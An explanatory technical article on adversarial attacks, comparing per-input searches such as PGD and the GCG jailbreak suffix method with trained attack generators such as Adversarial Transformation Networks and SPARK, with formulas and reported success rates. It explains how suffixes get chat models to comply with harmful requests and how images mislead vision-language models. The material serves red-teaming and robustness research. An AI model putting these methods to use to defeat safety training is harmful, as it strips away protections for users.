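# Trained attack generators and per-input adversarial optimization

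## Two ways to attack a model: search on each input, or train an attacker

An adversarial input is one chosen to make a machine-learning model give an output its developers or users did not want. The model under attack, called the target model, may be an image classifier, a chatbot or a system that handles both images and text. Adversarial inputs are useful to criminals and also to developers, who look for failures before release and train their models on the ones they find.

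Adversarial inputs can be produced in two ways. A per-input attack runs a new search for each input, either by following gradients or by querying the target model repeatedly. An attack generator is a network trained in advance on many inputs, so that it can produce an adversarial version of a new input without a new search. Training a network once to predict the solutions to many similar optimization problems is called amortization, a term that *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces to research on statistical inference. A common claim is that trained attackers are more diverse but weaker than per-input search. Whether this is true depends on how each kind of attacker works and how one defines strength and diversity.

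### Two examples

The best-known adversarial input is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took an image that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. People can't see the change, but GoogLeNet's label went from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints both images with their labels.

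Such small changes can matter because they add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε·m·n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if the limit on each pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

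In the language-model example, the target is a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests. The attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) adds a short string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) to the end of such a request, and the model complies instead of refusing. The added string is easy to notice because it usually reads as gibberish. The perturbation budget, which limits how far an adversarial input may differ from the original, is a cap on pixel changes in the first example and on the number of extra tokens in the second.

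### Searching on one input

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the per-input problem its standard form:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the fixed weights of the target model, and δ the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label less probability. S is the budget, most commonly the set of all δ that change no pixel by more than ε. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label t minimizes L(θ, x + δ, t) instead.

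Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves this problem in small steps. The attacker first runs the current image through the model and propagates the loss back to the pixels, which yields the gradient: for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, and then moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction of its sign. Last comes the projection, which returns any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the budget. In one line, with Π for the projection:

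xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.500 reaches 0.530 after three steps with a positive sign. A fourth step would bring it to 0.540, but the projection puts it back at 0.530. If the sign then turns negative, the next step moves the pixel to 0.520. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack amounts to a single step of this kind with α equal to ε.

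The loss has many local maxima, so PGD could get stuck on a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, even though the maxima were far apart. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. PGD is therefore a reasonable benchmark for a trained generator.

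Tokens are discrete, so an attack on text cannot change them in small steps. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, instead uses the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if a token in the added string were replaced by another from the vocabulary. A lower loss means that a compliant answer is more likely. This linear estimate is too crude to choose a swap by itself, so GCG uses it only to shortlist replacements. It then tests a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist on the model, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats. No projection is necessary, because every candidate is a legal string of the permitted length.

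Searching on each input is slow. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) reports a default of 500 steps, each with many passes through the model, which takes tens of minutes for a single prompt.

Both searches need white-box access, meaning access to the target model's weights and gradients. An attacker with only black-box access can prepare the attack on a surrogate model, whose weights and gradients are available, and hope that it also works on the target. The attacker can also query the target and learn from its outputs.

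### Training one network for many inputs

An attack generator moves the optimization from the perturbation to the weights of a network. Write G(x; φ) for the perturbation that a generator with weights φ produces for input x. Its training problem is

maximize (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + G(xᵢ; φ), yᵢ) over φ

where the sum runs over n training inputs. The loss and the target are the same as before. The search now looks for a single φ that does well on average, and the shortfall against the best perturbation for each separate input is the amortization gap.

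Generators can be kept near the perturbation budget in different ways. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, added a penalty for distance from the original image, so training balanced fooling the classifier against staying close to the original. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, built the limit into the network. Their generator, SPARK, alters an image so that vision-language models (chat models that accept images) describe a different image instead. Its last operation squeezes every value to between −1 and 1 and multiplies by ε, so no output can exceed the budget.

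With a white-box target, the gradient that reaches φ comes from the chain rule. The loss passes back through the frozen target to the pixels, exactly as in PGD, and then further back through the generator to its weights:

∇φ L = (∂G/∂φ)ᵀ · ∇ₓ L

Amos notes that if the network only outputs its own parameters and there is only one input, training it is the same as ordinary gradient descent on that input. PGD uses each gradient to update one perturbation and then discards it, whereas generator training stores the gradient's effect in weights that all inputs share. Once trained, a generator like Baluja and Fischer's can produce perturbations without gradients or access to the target model.

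The chain breaks if the target returns only answers, and also if the generator writes text, because choosing a token is not a differentiable operation. Policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning, gets round both obstacles. The generator becomes a probability distribution p(a | x; φ) over possible attacks a. The trainer samples some attacks, sends them to the target, scores each result with a reward R(a), and follows the estimate

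average over the samples of R(a) · ∇φ log p(a | x; φ)

This makes high-scoring attacks more probable. The method doesn't require backpropagation through the target, and Baluja and Fischer had already suggested using Williams's 1992 version to train their networks against a black box. Training needs many attempts because each one yields only a single reward value, whereas a white-box gradient gives a number for every pixel.

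A generator can maximize expected reward by repeating its single best attack, so the plain objective doesn't encourage variety. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used language models to write test questions for another model, a practice called red teaming. 78% of the questions from one of these attackers contained the same word.

The generator can be trained directly on the attack objective, as described so far, or by regression. For regression, the trainer runs a per-input search on many inputs, stores the solutions, and trains the generator to reproduce them. The simplest version minimizes the squared distance between G(x; φ) and the stored solution for x.

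| | Regression onto solved attacks | Direct optimization of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Needs beforehand | a finished search for every training input | nothing |
| Needs during training | no contact with the target | gradients or rewards from the target or a surrogate |
| If an input has many good attacks | may fall between them | settles on any one |
| Typical weakness | counts all errors of equal size alike, harmless or not | can stick in a poor local optimum |

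The third row matters more for attacks than for many other uses of amortization. Amos warns that regression can fail when a problem has several correct solutions, and Mądry and colleagues found that this is the case for attacks. A generator that minimizes squared distance to several equally good perturbations will output something near their average. Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the line between pairs of maxima. It was lower by a constant factor in the middle but still well above the loss at a random point, so averaged attacks should be weaker but not useless. Text generators mostly avoid this problem because a language model outputs a distribution over strings and can give some probability to each of several solutions.

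Semi-amortized attacks fall between these two approaches, in that a trained attacker still uses gradients, queries or weight updates on each new case. The simplest kind starts a per-input search from the generator's output.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

The usual measure of an attack's strength is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the attack succeeds. It means little without the number of attempts per case. Suppose a fixed attacker succeeds with probability p on each independent draw. Best-of-N counts a case as a success if any of N draws works, so its success probability is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 1%, this is 1% with one attempt and 63% with a hundred.

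*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens mixing such rates to a drug trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Readers also can't work out the success rate over many attempts from the average one-attempt rate. An attacker that succeeds 2% of the time on half the cases and never on the others also averages 1% on one attempt, but on average it succeeds on only 43% of cases within a hundred attempts. In an experiment on 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, which sets how random a model's replies are. The average one-attempt rate hardly moved except at the highest settings, while the distribution of success probabilities over the prompts changed greatly.

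The formula also assumes that the draws differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of best-of-N attacks, describes a run in which each behaviour had one fixed attack string and the target's randomness was switched off, so the hundred "attempts" differed only through accidents of computer scheduling. The paper's remedy is to report the number of distinct responses divided by N. It also reports the expected number of queries to the first success, which is (M + 1)/(k + 1) for k successes among M stored draws. With 4 successes in 100 draws, that is about 20 queries.

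Measuring an attack also requires a criterion for success. Zhang and Wei ran GCG for only 20 steps and reported an average attack success rate (ASR) of 75% on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. But they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and acknowledged that this test produces both false positives and false negatives.

### Transfer

An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model it was not prepared against. Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer between two versions of one classifier, an ordinary one and one hardened by training on adversarial images. The ordinary version misclassified 89.4% of the images prepared against it and 40.9% of those prepared against the hardened version. The hardened version misclassified 19.6% of the images prepared against the ordinary one.

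A generator that does better on its surrogates, the models used to train it, may not transfer better to other models. Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK on three open vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for a model, and tested it on vision-language models whose gradients it never used. SPARK applies one small network four times. When they gave each pass its own weights, the larger generator reached a lower loss in training and on validation images, but its attack success rate on the unseen models fell from 53.4% to 50.8%. They suggest that the shared weights kept the generator from overfitting to the surrogates.

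### Diversity, in two senses

Diversity is how much successful attacks differ, either across inputs or across repeated attempts on the same input. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates the two by first generating varied goals, then using a trained attacker to look for varied ways to achieve each goal.

*OpenRT* (2026), a toolkit that ran many published attacks on multimodal models, measures how much an attack's prompts differ across queries. Some methods scored below 0.001, which means they produced virtually the same prompt for every query. Diversity did not predict success. One attack with a diversity of 0.174 succeeded in 97.5% of cases against GPT-5.2, while one of the high-diversity methods succeeded in 11.0%. *X-Teaming* (2025) measures diversity among attacks for the same goal. It draws ten attack plans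 for one goal, converts them to embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together) and averages the distances between them.

The choice of diversity metric also matters. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences a text shares with earlier ones, so it treats a paraphrase as new. Embeddings catch paraphrases, but *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that two attacks can have distant embeddings without differing in style or kind of harm.

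A generator that maps each input to one output can produce diverse attacks across inputs, but only one attack per input. PGD from random starts finds different solutions for the same input. Mądry and colleagues found that its solutions for one image were nearly at right angles to each other, but this alone does not establish that the solutions exploit different weaknesses, because random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The claim that trained attackers are more diverse could therefore be true across inputs and false on a single input.

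### Cost, and when training pays

Researchers measure the effort an attack requires by counting steps, time or queries, and for a per-input search it varies with the input. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026), which studies attacks that hide pedestrians from detectors, defines an input's difficulty as the expected effort of attacking it. A generator with a fixed number of passes requires the same effort on easy and hard inputs.

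Shahgir and colleagues compare the two approaches. Their strongest per-input baseline, PRAFAttack, takes 300 gradient steps through the same three surrogate encoders. The rates below are averages over six open vision-language models, with one altered image per case and a language model as judge. Compute is in trillions of floating-point operations.

| Attack | Compute per image | ASR, image classes used in training | ASR, classes held out | ASR, a different dataset |
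|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAFAttack from a random start | 57.0 | 61.6% | 58.8% | 43.0% |
| SPARK alone, four passes | 0.37 | 53.4% | 40.8% | 19.9% |
| SPARK, then PRAFAttack | about 57.4 | 69.0% | 66.6% | 52.0% |

The generator alone does about 1/150 of the computation, but scores 8 points lower on familiar classes and 23 points lower on the unfamiliar dataset. Starting PRAFAttack from SPARK's output works better than a random start in every setting. On the familiar classes, PRAFAttack then reaches 63.4% in 50 steps, more than it reaches in 300 steps from a random start. When PRAFAttack used a stronger set of five surrogates, starting from SPARK's output also raised average ASR on three closed models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, from 48.8% to 53.2%.

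These figures leave out the cost of training. The break-even count, the number of attacks after which a generator has paid for itself, is

training cost ÷ (cost of one search − cost of one generated attack)

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that training a generator of text attacks takes 400 GPU-hours and that one search takes half a GPU-hour. The generator needs a tenth of a GPU-hour per prompt because its user draws many candidates and tests each one. It therefore uses 0.4 fewer GPU-hours per prompt than search, which makes up for its training after 1,000 prompts. A developer who tests every new version of a model on tens of thousands of prompts will pass that number quickly, but someone attacking a single prompt would use less compute by searching.

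The count assumes that both methods succeed equally often; if they don't, the fair comparison is compute per success. The count also restarts whenever a change in the task forces retraining. SPARK needed no retraining for the five-surrogate attack, but a smaller perturbation budget did require it. When Shahgir and colleagues halved ε and shrank or clipped the old generator's output to fit, ASR was at most 5.3%. A new generator trained for the smaller budget reached 22.1%, compared with 22.5% for PRAFAttack.

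## What should be lost when one network replaces many searches

SPARK alone scored below per-input search on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Part of any such shortfall follows from arithmetic, so it would arise with any network and any target. Its size depends on how much the best attack varies between inputs, how the generator learns, and how well the search it replaces works.

### The inequality and its limits

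Write ℓᵢ(δ) for L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), the target's loss on input i after perturbation δ, and let δᵢ* be the perturbation in the budget S that makes this loss as large as possible. A generator must also output a member of S, whatever its weights φ, and no member of S does better than the best one. So for every input

ℓᵢ(G(xᵢ; φ)) ≤ ℓᵢ(δᵢ*)

Averaging over the n inputs preserves the inequality. Because it holds for every φ, it also holds for the best φ:

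max over φ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(G(xᵢ; φ)) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ in S of ℓᵢ(δ)

The two sides are equal only if a single set of weights produces a best perturbation for every input. The proof uses nothing specific to images, so it also covers attacks on text, where δ is a string of tokens. If ℓ is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, the inequality applies to ASR. Choosing the generator's output at random doesn't help on a single draw, because the expected loss is an average over members of S. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) notes the same relation in statistical inference, where a shared network optimizes a lower bound on what separate optimizations could reach.

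A real generator also falls short of the best generator. Let M be the mean of the per-input maxima over a set of inputs and V(φ) the mean loss that the generator achieves on them. Let φ* be the best weights for the training inputs and φ̂ the weights at which training stopped. The amortization gap on new inputs, M − V(φ̂), is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Definition | What tends to shrink it |
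|---|---|---|
| Capacity gap | M − V(φ*), on training inputs | a larger or more flexible network |
| Training gap | V(φ*) − V(φ̂), on training inputs | longer training or a better training objective |
| Generalization gap | M − V(φ̂) on new inputs, minus the same on training inputs | more varied training inputs, sometimes a smaller network |

Unlike the capacity and training gaps, the generalization gap can be negative if the new inputs happen to suit the generator better than the old ones did.

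The remedies can conflict. *Amortized Inference Regularization* argues that a network with too little capacity cannot represent the mapping from inputs to solutions, but that one with too much generalizes worse, and it proposes restricting capacity. SPARK's results suggest how large the generalization gap can be, because 10 to 15 points of its shortfall against PRAFAttack appeared only on unfamiliar images.

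The inequality compares the generator with exact maximization, which nobody can carry out on a deep network. It does not cover approximate searches such as PRAFAttack. PGD and GCG are also approximate, because they stop at a local optimum or when their steps run out. Their results and the generator's both lie below the true maximum, and either can be higher, so a good generator can beat a short or badly tuned search.

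Amos gives an example from statistical inference in which a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while optimization from scratch needed 8 seconds to reach the same quality. The network would probably have given better solutions within a one-second limit, but optimization might have overtaken it given a minute.

The same thing happens with attacks. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) trained a recurrent network to choose the steps of an image attack and ran it against four versions of the classifier VGG-16, each hardened by a different defence. Over ten steps, it always reached a higher loss than the hand-designed attacks, and its lead was widest in the earliest steps. When it ran for 40 steps, four times as many as in training, it was about as strong as PGD with 100 steps. The attack is semi-amortized because it still iterates on each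 input. Training made the search faster, but PGD could match the learned attack by taking more steps.

Amos suggests that an amortized optimizer may excel where gradient search does poorly, because it can use information from other instances of the problem. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) makes a similar case for images. Its per-input version learned a distribution of perturbations for each image and was about k times slower than PGD because it estimated each gradient from k random samples. The paper replaced these separate optimizations with one generator, which could learn structures that adversarial perturbations share and apply them to other images.

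### Three small examples

The first example is a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1, which computes w·x + b and outputs the sign. An attacker who may shift each pixel by at most ε wants to make the margin, y(w·x + b), as low as possible. A perturbation changes the margin by y Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ. Each pixel contributes separately, so the attacker pushes every pixel to its limit:

δⱼ = −ε · y · sign(wⱼ)

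With w = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the best perturbation for an image labelled +1 is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.35. The best perturbation depends on the image only through its label, and switching the label flips its sign. A generator therefore loses nothing compared with a separate search for each image, because it only has to store one pattern and choose the sign. It can work out the sign from x, since the classifier's own output gives the label of any correctly classified image.

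Even if deep networks behave almost linearly around each image, as Goodfellow and colleagues' view suggests, their effective weights can differ from one image to another. The best perturbation then depends on x, and the generator has to predict how, so near-linearity alone does not imply that generators lose little against deep networks.

In the second example, the perturbation is a single number between −1 and +1. Half the inputs fail only at +1 and the other half only at −1. Per-input search succeeds on all of them, but one perturbation shared by all inputs succeeds on 50% if it is +1 or −1, and on none otherwise. If 70% of the inputs failed only at +1 and the rest only at −1, the best shared perturbation would succeed on 70%.

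A generator that reads x can do better if it can tell which half an input belongs to. In principle, x is always enough to determine the half, because the target is a fixed function of its input. But the rule that separates the halves may be as complicated as the target itself, and a small network may be unable to represent it, in which case the 50-point loss is a capacity gap.

In the third example, every input fails at both +1 and −1. A search from a random start returns one or the other, each about half the time, and a trainer stores the results for regression. If nothing in x predicts which solution the search happened to find, the expected squared error of an output g is

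½(g − 1)² + ½(g + 1)² = g² + 1

This training objective is smallest at g = 0, where the attack fails on every input. A generator that always output +1 would have succeeded on every input, so the failure comes from the objective. Direct optimization avoids this failure when the target's loss rises towards both ends, because following the gradient from any point except the exact middle leads to a solution.

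A large network trained on few examples might instead memorize which solution the search found for each input. Its training error would be zero and its attacks on those inputs would all work, but on a new input it could output anything between the solutions it memorized.

The example exaggerates the danger for images, since Mądry and colleagues found that the loss falls between two solutions but does not collapse. The trainer can also avoid the problem by starting every search from the same point, which in this example always gives the same solution. Amos notes that regression can also use the likelihood under a model that predicts a distribution of solutions. Such a model would give +1 and −1 a probability of one half each, so every draw would succeed.

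### What a mean success rate hides

Drawing at random also changes the second example. A generator that outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability has a 50% chance of succeeding on each input, so its ASR on one attempt is 50%, the same as that of a generator that always outputs +1. The random generator's ASR rises to 75% after two draws and 99.9% after ten, while the constant generator's stays at 50%.

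The mean success rate per draw therefore leaves a wide range of outcomes open. The best-of-N formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, curves downward as p rises, so for a given mean m its average is highest when all cases are equally easy. It is also never less than p, so its average is at least m. Hence

m ≤ success after N draws ≤ 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ

At a mean of 20%, ten draws can break anywhere from 20% to 89% of cases:

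| How success per draw is spread, with a mean of 20% | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every case | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Evenly between 0% and 40% | 20% | 77% | 97.5% |
| 100% on one fifth of cases, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined this spread in real attacks. They used data from an earlier best-of-N study, in which attackers repeatedly tried 159 harmful requests from a test set called HarmBench on several chat models. Researchers had found that the average ASR after k attempts follows a power law:

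−log(ASR after k attempts) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

When ASR is close to 100%, the left side is roughly the share of requests that the model still withstands. The pattern was puzzling because the chance that the model withstands k independent attempts at any one request shrinks exponentially with k, which is much faster than a power law.

Requests with very small p explain this. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Attacks succeed quickly on easy requests, and the average then depends on how many difficult ones remain. Halving the surviving share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if b = 1, as with the even spread in the table, but 32 times as many if b = 0.2. Llama 3 8B was an exception, and its ASR rose faster than any power law. The attackers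 had succeeded on every request within their budget, so no group of very difficult requests slowed the average down.

Estimating how many difficult cases there are takes many draws. A case with p = 0.5% will produce no success in 100 draws about 61% of the time, so it looks the same as a case where no attack ever succeeds. Schaeffer and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a distribution of p whose mass between zero and the smallest measurable rate matches the observed share of cases with no successes. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the averaged curve.

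For a trained attacker, extra draws can therefore recover part of the amortization gap, but only on inputs where the generator gives some probability to an attack that works. A generator that almost always produces the same attack will have p near 1 on some inputs and near 0 on others, so its best-of-N curve will level off early. Unlike a per-input search, a fixed generator can't use failed attempts to choose the next one.

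### The gap in variational autoencoders

Researchers measured amortization gaps in statistical inference before they measured them in most kinds of attack. A variational autoencoder represents each image by a few hidden numbers. Its decoder turns hidden numbers into images, and its encoder estimates which hidden numbers could have produced a given image. This estimate is a probability distribution, usually a mean and a variance for each hidden number. Older methods fitted the distribution separately for each image, and the encoder replaces that fitting just as an attack generator replaces per-input optimization.

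Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, compared the two approaches on the same trained models. Their score was a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to an image, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm). They first scored the encoder's distribution, then replaced it with a mean and variance optimized for each image by gradient steps, stopping once the average score had not improved for ten successive blocks of 100 steps. The difference between the two scores is the amortization gap. The difference between the optimized score and the estimated true log-probability is the approximation gap, which arises because even the best distribution of the permitted shape may not fit the true posterior.

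The table gives their results on training images, with 1,000 images each from the first two sets and 100 from the third.

| Images | Amortization gap (nats) | Approximation gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 4.22 | 3.06 |
| CIFAR-10, reduced to 3 bits per pixel | 37.47 | 14.75 |

The amortization gap was about half of the total gap on the digits and nearly three quarters on the most complex images. With a gap of 1.34 nats, the encoder's bound on an image's probability is lower than the optimized bound by a factor of about 3.8.

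When Cremer and colleagues trained models with larger encoders, the amortization gap fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on the digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on the clothing. They also froze one decoder and trained new encoders without hidden layers for it. The gap was then 43.22 nats with the usual simple distribution and 12.86 with a more flexible one. The flexible distribution has extra trainable parts, which apparently made up for some of the encoder's weakness.

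Tests on held-out images showed that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder did. A model with a larger encoder fitted held-out clothing images about as well as a model with a flexible distribution, but its encoder scored significantly worse on them. So a larger network can shrink the capacity gap but widen the generalization gap.

These numbers do not carry over directly to attacks. Cremer and colleagues trained their decoder alongside its encoder and found that it adapted to the kind of distribution the encoder could output. A target model doesn't adapt to suit an attack generator, and its developers may train it to resist one. Cremer and colleagues also used gradient search to find the optimum for each image, so a better search could have revealed a larger gap.

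*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes the usual remedy, which is to start from the network's answer and refine it for each data point. Starting PRAFAttack from SPARK's output applies the same idea to attacks. Amos distinguishes this warm start from training the network through the refinement, so that it learns to produce answers that refine well. He cites a comparison by Kim and colleagues in which training through the refinement worked better.

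The drawback is computation. Suppose the refinement takes one gradient step of size α downhill on an objective f. The derivative of the refined answer with respect to the starting point is then

I − α∇²f

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of f. With K steps, the trainer must multiply K such matrices, or at least compute their effect on a vector. Some methods drop the second derivatives and treat the whole product as the identity, which Amos reports works well in some cases.

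### Does search reach further than training?

The inequality applies to a fixed set of inputs and a fixed budget. A broader argument concerns what happens as compute grows. Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written as part of work at the AI company Conjecture, distinguishes direct optimizers, which compute a fresh answer to each new problem, from amortized optimizers, which learn a mapping from problems to solutions and apply it. The essay is about the safety of future AI systems, but per-input attacks are also direct optimizers, and attack generators are amortized ones.

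Millidge argues that, with unlimited compute, a direct optimizer finds the best solution that exists, even one unlike any seen before, while an amortized optimizer finds the best possible model of the solutions in its training data. If those data contain no very strong solution, more compute only makes the network better at reproducing weaker ones. A chess program that searches can play arbitrarily well given only the rules and enough compute, whereas one that learns from games would need millions of them. Millidge therefore expects amortized systems to stay close to their past behaviour and to gain less and less from extra compute and data.

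For attacks, this predicts that a generator trained on stored attacks will produce variations on them, however large it is, while a search given enough time can find new kinds. The prediction is plausible for regression, where the stored solutions define success. It is weaker for generators trained directly on the objective. As one reply to the essay explains, developers with more compute for reinforcement learning mostly use it to gather more experience. With unlimited compute, the training data would include every outcome a direct optimizer could find, except any ruled out by the way the system explores. A red-teaming model that learns by attacking its target generates its own data, so it is limited by exploration and is never rewarded for a kind of attack it never tries.

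Another reply compares two ways of using a reward model, a network that scores answers, to get better answers from a language model. Rejection sampling generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers at the first attempt. Both optimize the same score, but rejection sampling uses its compute on each question rather than beforehand in training. The commenter points to research that measured differences in how the two methods over-optimized an imperfect reward model. The equivalent comparison in red-teaming is between best-of-N draws from an untrained attacker and a few draws from a trained one. Attacks that exploit errors in the judge, the model that decides whether an attack worked, could inflate the two success rates by different amounts.

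Millidge emphasizes that real systems also mix the two types. The Go program AlphaGo uses a trained network to propose good moves and a tree search to choose among them. Millidge considers a mainly amortized hybrid the most likely design for advanced AI. For such a system, the useful comparison is among ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between training and search.

The most contested question is whether a trained network might search internally. Millidge thinks this is possible but difficult in current networks, because each pass has a fixed length and offers little support for branching or repetition. He allows that a language model could search across passes, since each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. One critic replies that nobody knows what structure a search requires, and that language models already imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest something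 close to search. Another answers that training could have given the models heuristics that resemble search from the outside. Studying a network's outputs alone may not show whether it searches.

For attacks, it matters more whether the attacker receives feedback. A generator that searches internally but never sees the target's responses can use only what its weights have captured about the target. That knowledge goes out of date if the developers patch the target, whereas a per-input attack with access to the new version would not have this problem.

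Millidge's argument also holds only if further search can find stronger attacks, and the perturbation budget may leave little room for that. The losses in Mądry and colleagues' restarts cluster tightly, which suggests that on small images a search soon approaches the highest loss that gradients can find. If so, a good generator could come close to that loss. Text leaves far more room for search. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and neither a search nor a training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

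Experiments on attackers can test these views. If Millidge is right, a generator's disadvantage should grow as inputs and targets become less like those in its training, and extra compute at attack time should help a search more than it helps repeated sampling from fixed weights. It would count against him if a generator trained by regression regularly broke targets that the search behind its training data had failed to break, even after a long run. If his critics are right, generators trained by reinforcement learning should keep improving with more training and find kinds of attack that were absent from their starting material. If mixtures are the natural design, a generator combined with search should beat either one alone at the same total compute, including training.

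## Adversarial Transformation Networks: an image generator from 2017

The belief that trained attack generators are fast and diverse goes back at least to March 2017, when Baluja and Fischer, two researchers at Google, described image generators they called Adversarial Transformation Networks (ATNs). In the abstract, they said the method was fast to run and had "exceptional diversity of output". Their experiments measured how often the generators succeeded, but the evidence for speed and diversity is much weaker.

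### The two-part loss

Every ATN aims at one target class, such as "volcano", so an attacker who wants four wrong labels must train four networks. Write g for the generator, f for the frozen classifier, which outputs a probability for each class, and t for the target class. Training minimizes

Σᵢ [ β · D(g(xᵢ), xᵢ) + D(f(g(xᵢ)), r(f(xᵢ), t)) ]

over the weights of g. D is the L2 loss, which adds up squared differences. The first term is the penalty for distance from the original. The second pushes the classifier's output towards r, the list of probabilities that the attacker would like to see. The similarity weight β sets how much closeness counts. It only puts a price on change, so no pixel has a hard limit of the kind that PGD enforces.

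Baluja and Fischer used a reranking function for r. It copies the classifier's original probabilities, raises that of class t to α times the largest one, and rescales the list so that it adds up to 1. They set α to 1.5, so with volcano as t, an image that the classifier rates 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% volcano gets the list 36% cat, 10% dog and 54% volcano. The simplest r would instead give class t a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Reranking keeps the other classes in order, which the researchers expected to require smaller changes to the image. Training needs no human labels, since the list comes from the classifier's own output.

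Although the second term is a regression, it avoids the averaging problem, in which a generator's output falls between several good attacks. It compares the classifier's outputs rather than the perturbations, so any altered image that produces the desired list is a perfect solution. But it also penalizes an attack for making the classifier too confident in the target class. In the example, an image rated 99% volcano would have a higher loss than one rated 54%. A successful ATN attack therefore tends to leave the original class a close second.

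The generator can be a perturbation network or an adversarial autoencoder. The perturbation network computes a change G(x) and outputs tanh(x + G(x)), so with small initial weights it starts by making only small changes. The adversarial autoencoder redraws the whole image. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, and here the second loss term pushes the reproduction towards class t. In both forms, tanh keeps pixel values in the valid range from −1 to 1 but does not keep them close to their original values.

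### Handwritten digits

Baluja and Fischer first attacked a classifier that read MNIST digits with 98.6% accuracy. They trained adversarial autoencoders with three architectures and three values of β, using a separate network for each of the ten target digits. The table shows how often the classifier assigned an altered test image to the target digit, with one attempt per image. It excludes images that the classifier already assigned to that digit before they were altered.

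| Generator | β = 0.010 (strictest) | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 (loosest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers only | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutions, then a fully connected layer | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutions, then upsampling layers | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

Cutting β to a tenth raised the success rate by 25 to 27 percentage points, but the altered digits looked less like the originals. The changes mostly darkened faint strokes and left the background empty. In more than 91% of the successes, the classifier still ranked the original digit second.

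The researchers also tried giving the generators the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer for the image under attack. Success rates changed by −2.7 to +6.3 points. So the generators' failures probably didn't come from a lack of information about how the classifier processes each image, at least the information in that layer.

Some images were much harder to attack than others. Baluja and Fischer passed 1,000 digits through ten generators of the upsampling type at β = 0.005, one for each target, and all ten succeeded on 283 digits (28.3%). If failures had been spread randomly across images, the average success rate of 82.5% would have meant that all ten succeeded on at most about 18%, even counting each digit's own class as a certain success. The failures must therefore have clustered on difficult images, which the average does not show.

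The attacks transferred poorly to four other MNIST classifiers. The researchers then trained a generator against three classifiers at once. The table gives the results at β = 0.005.

| Classifier | Generator trained against the primary classifier only | Generator trained against three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| Alternate 0 (same architecture as the primary) | 15.7% | 34.7% (unseen) |
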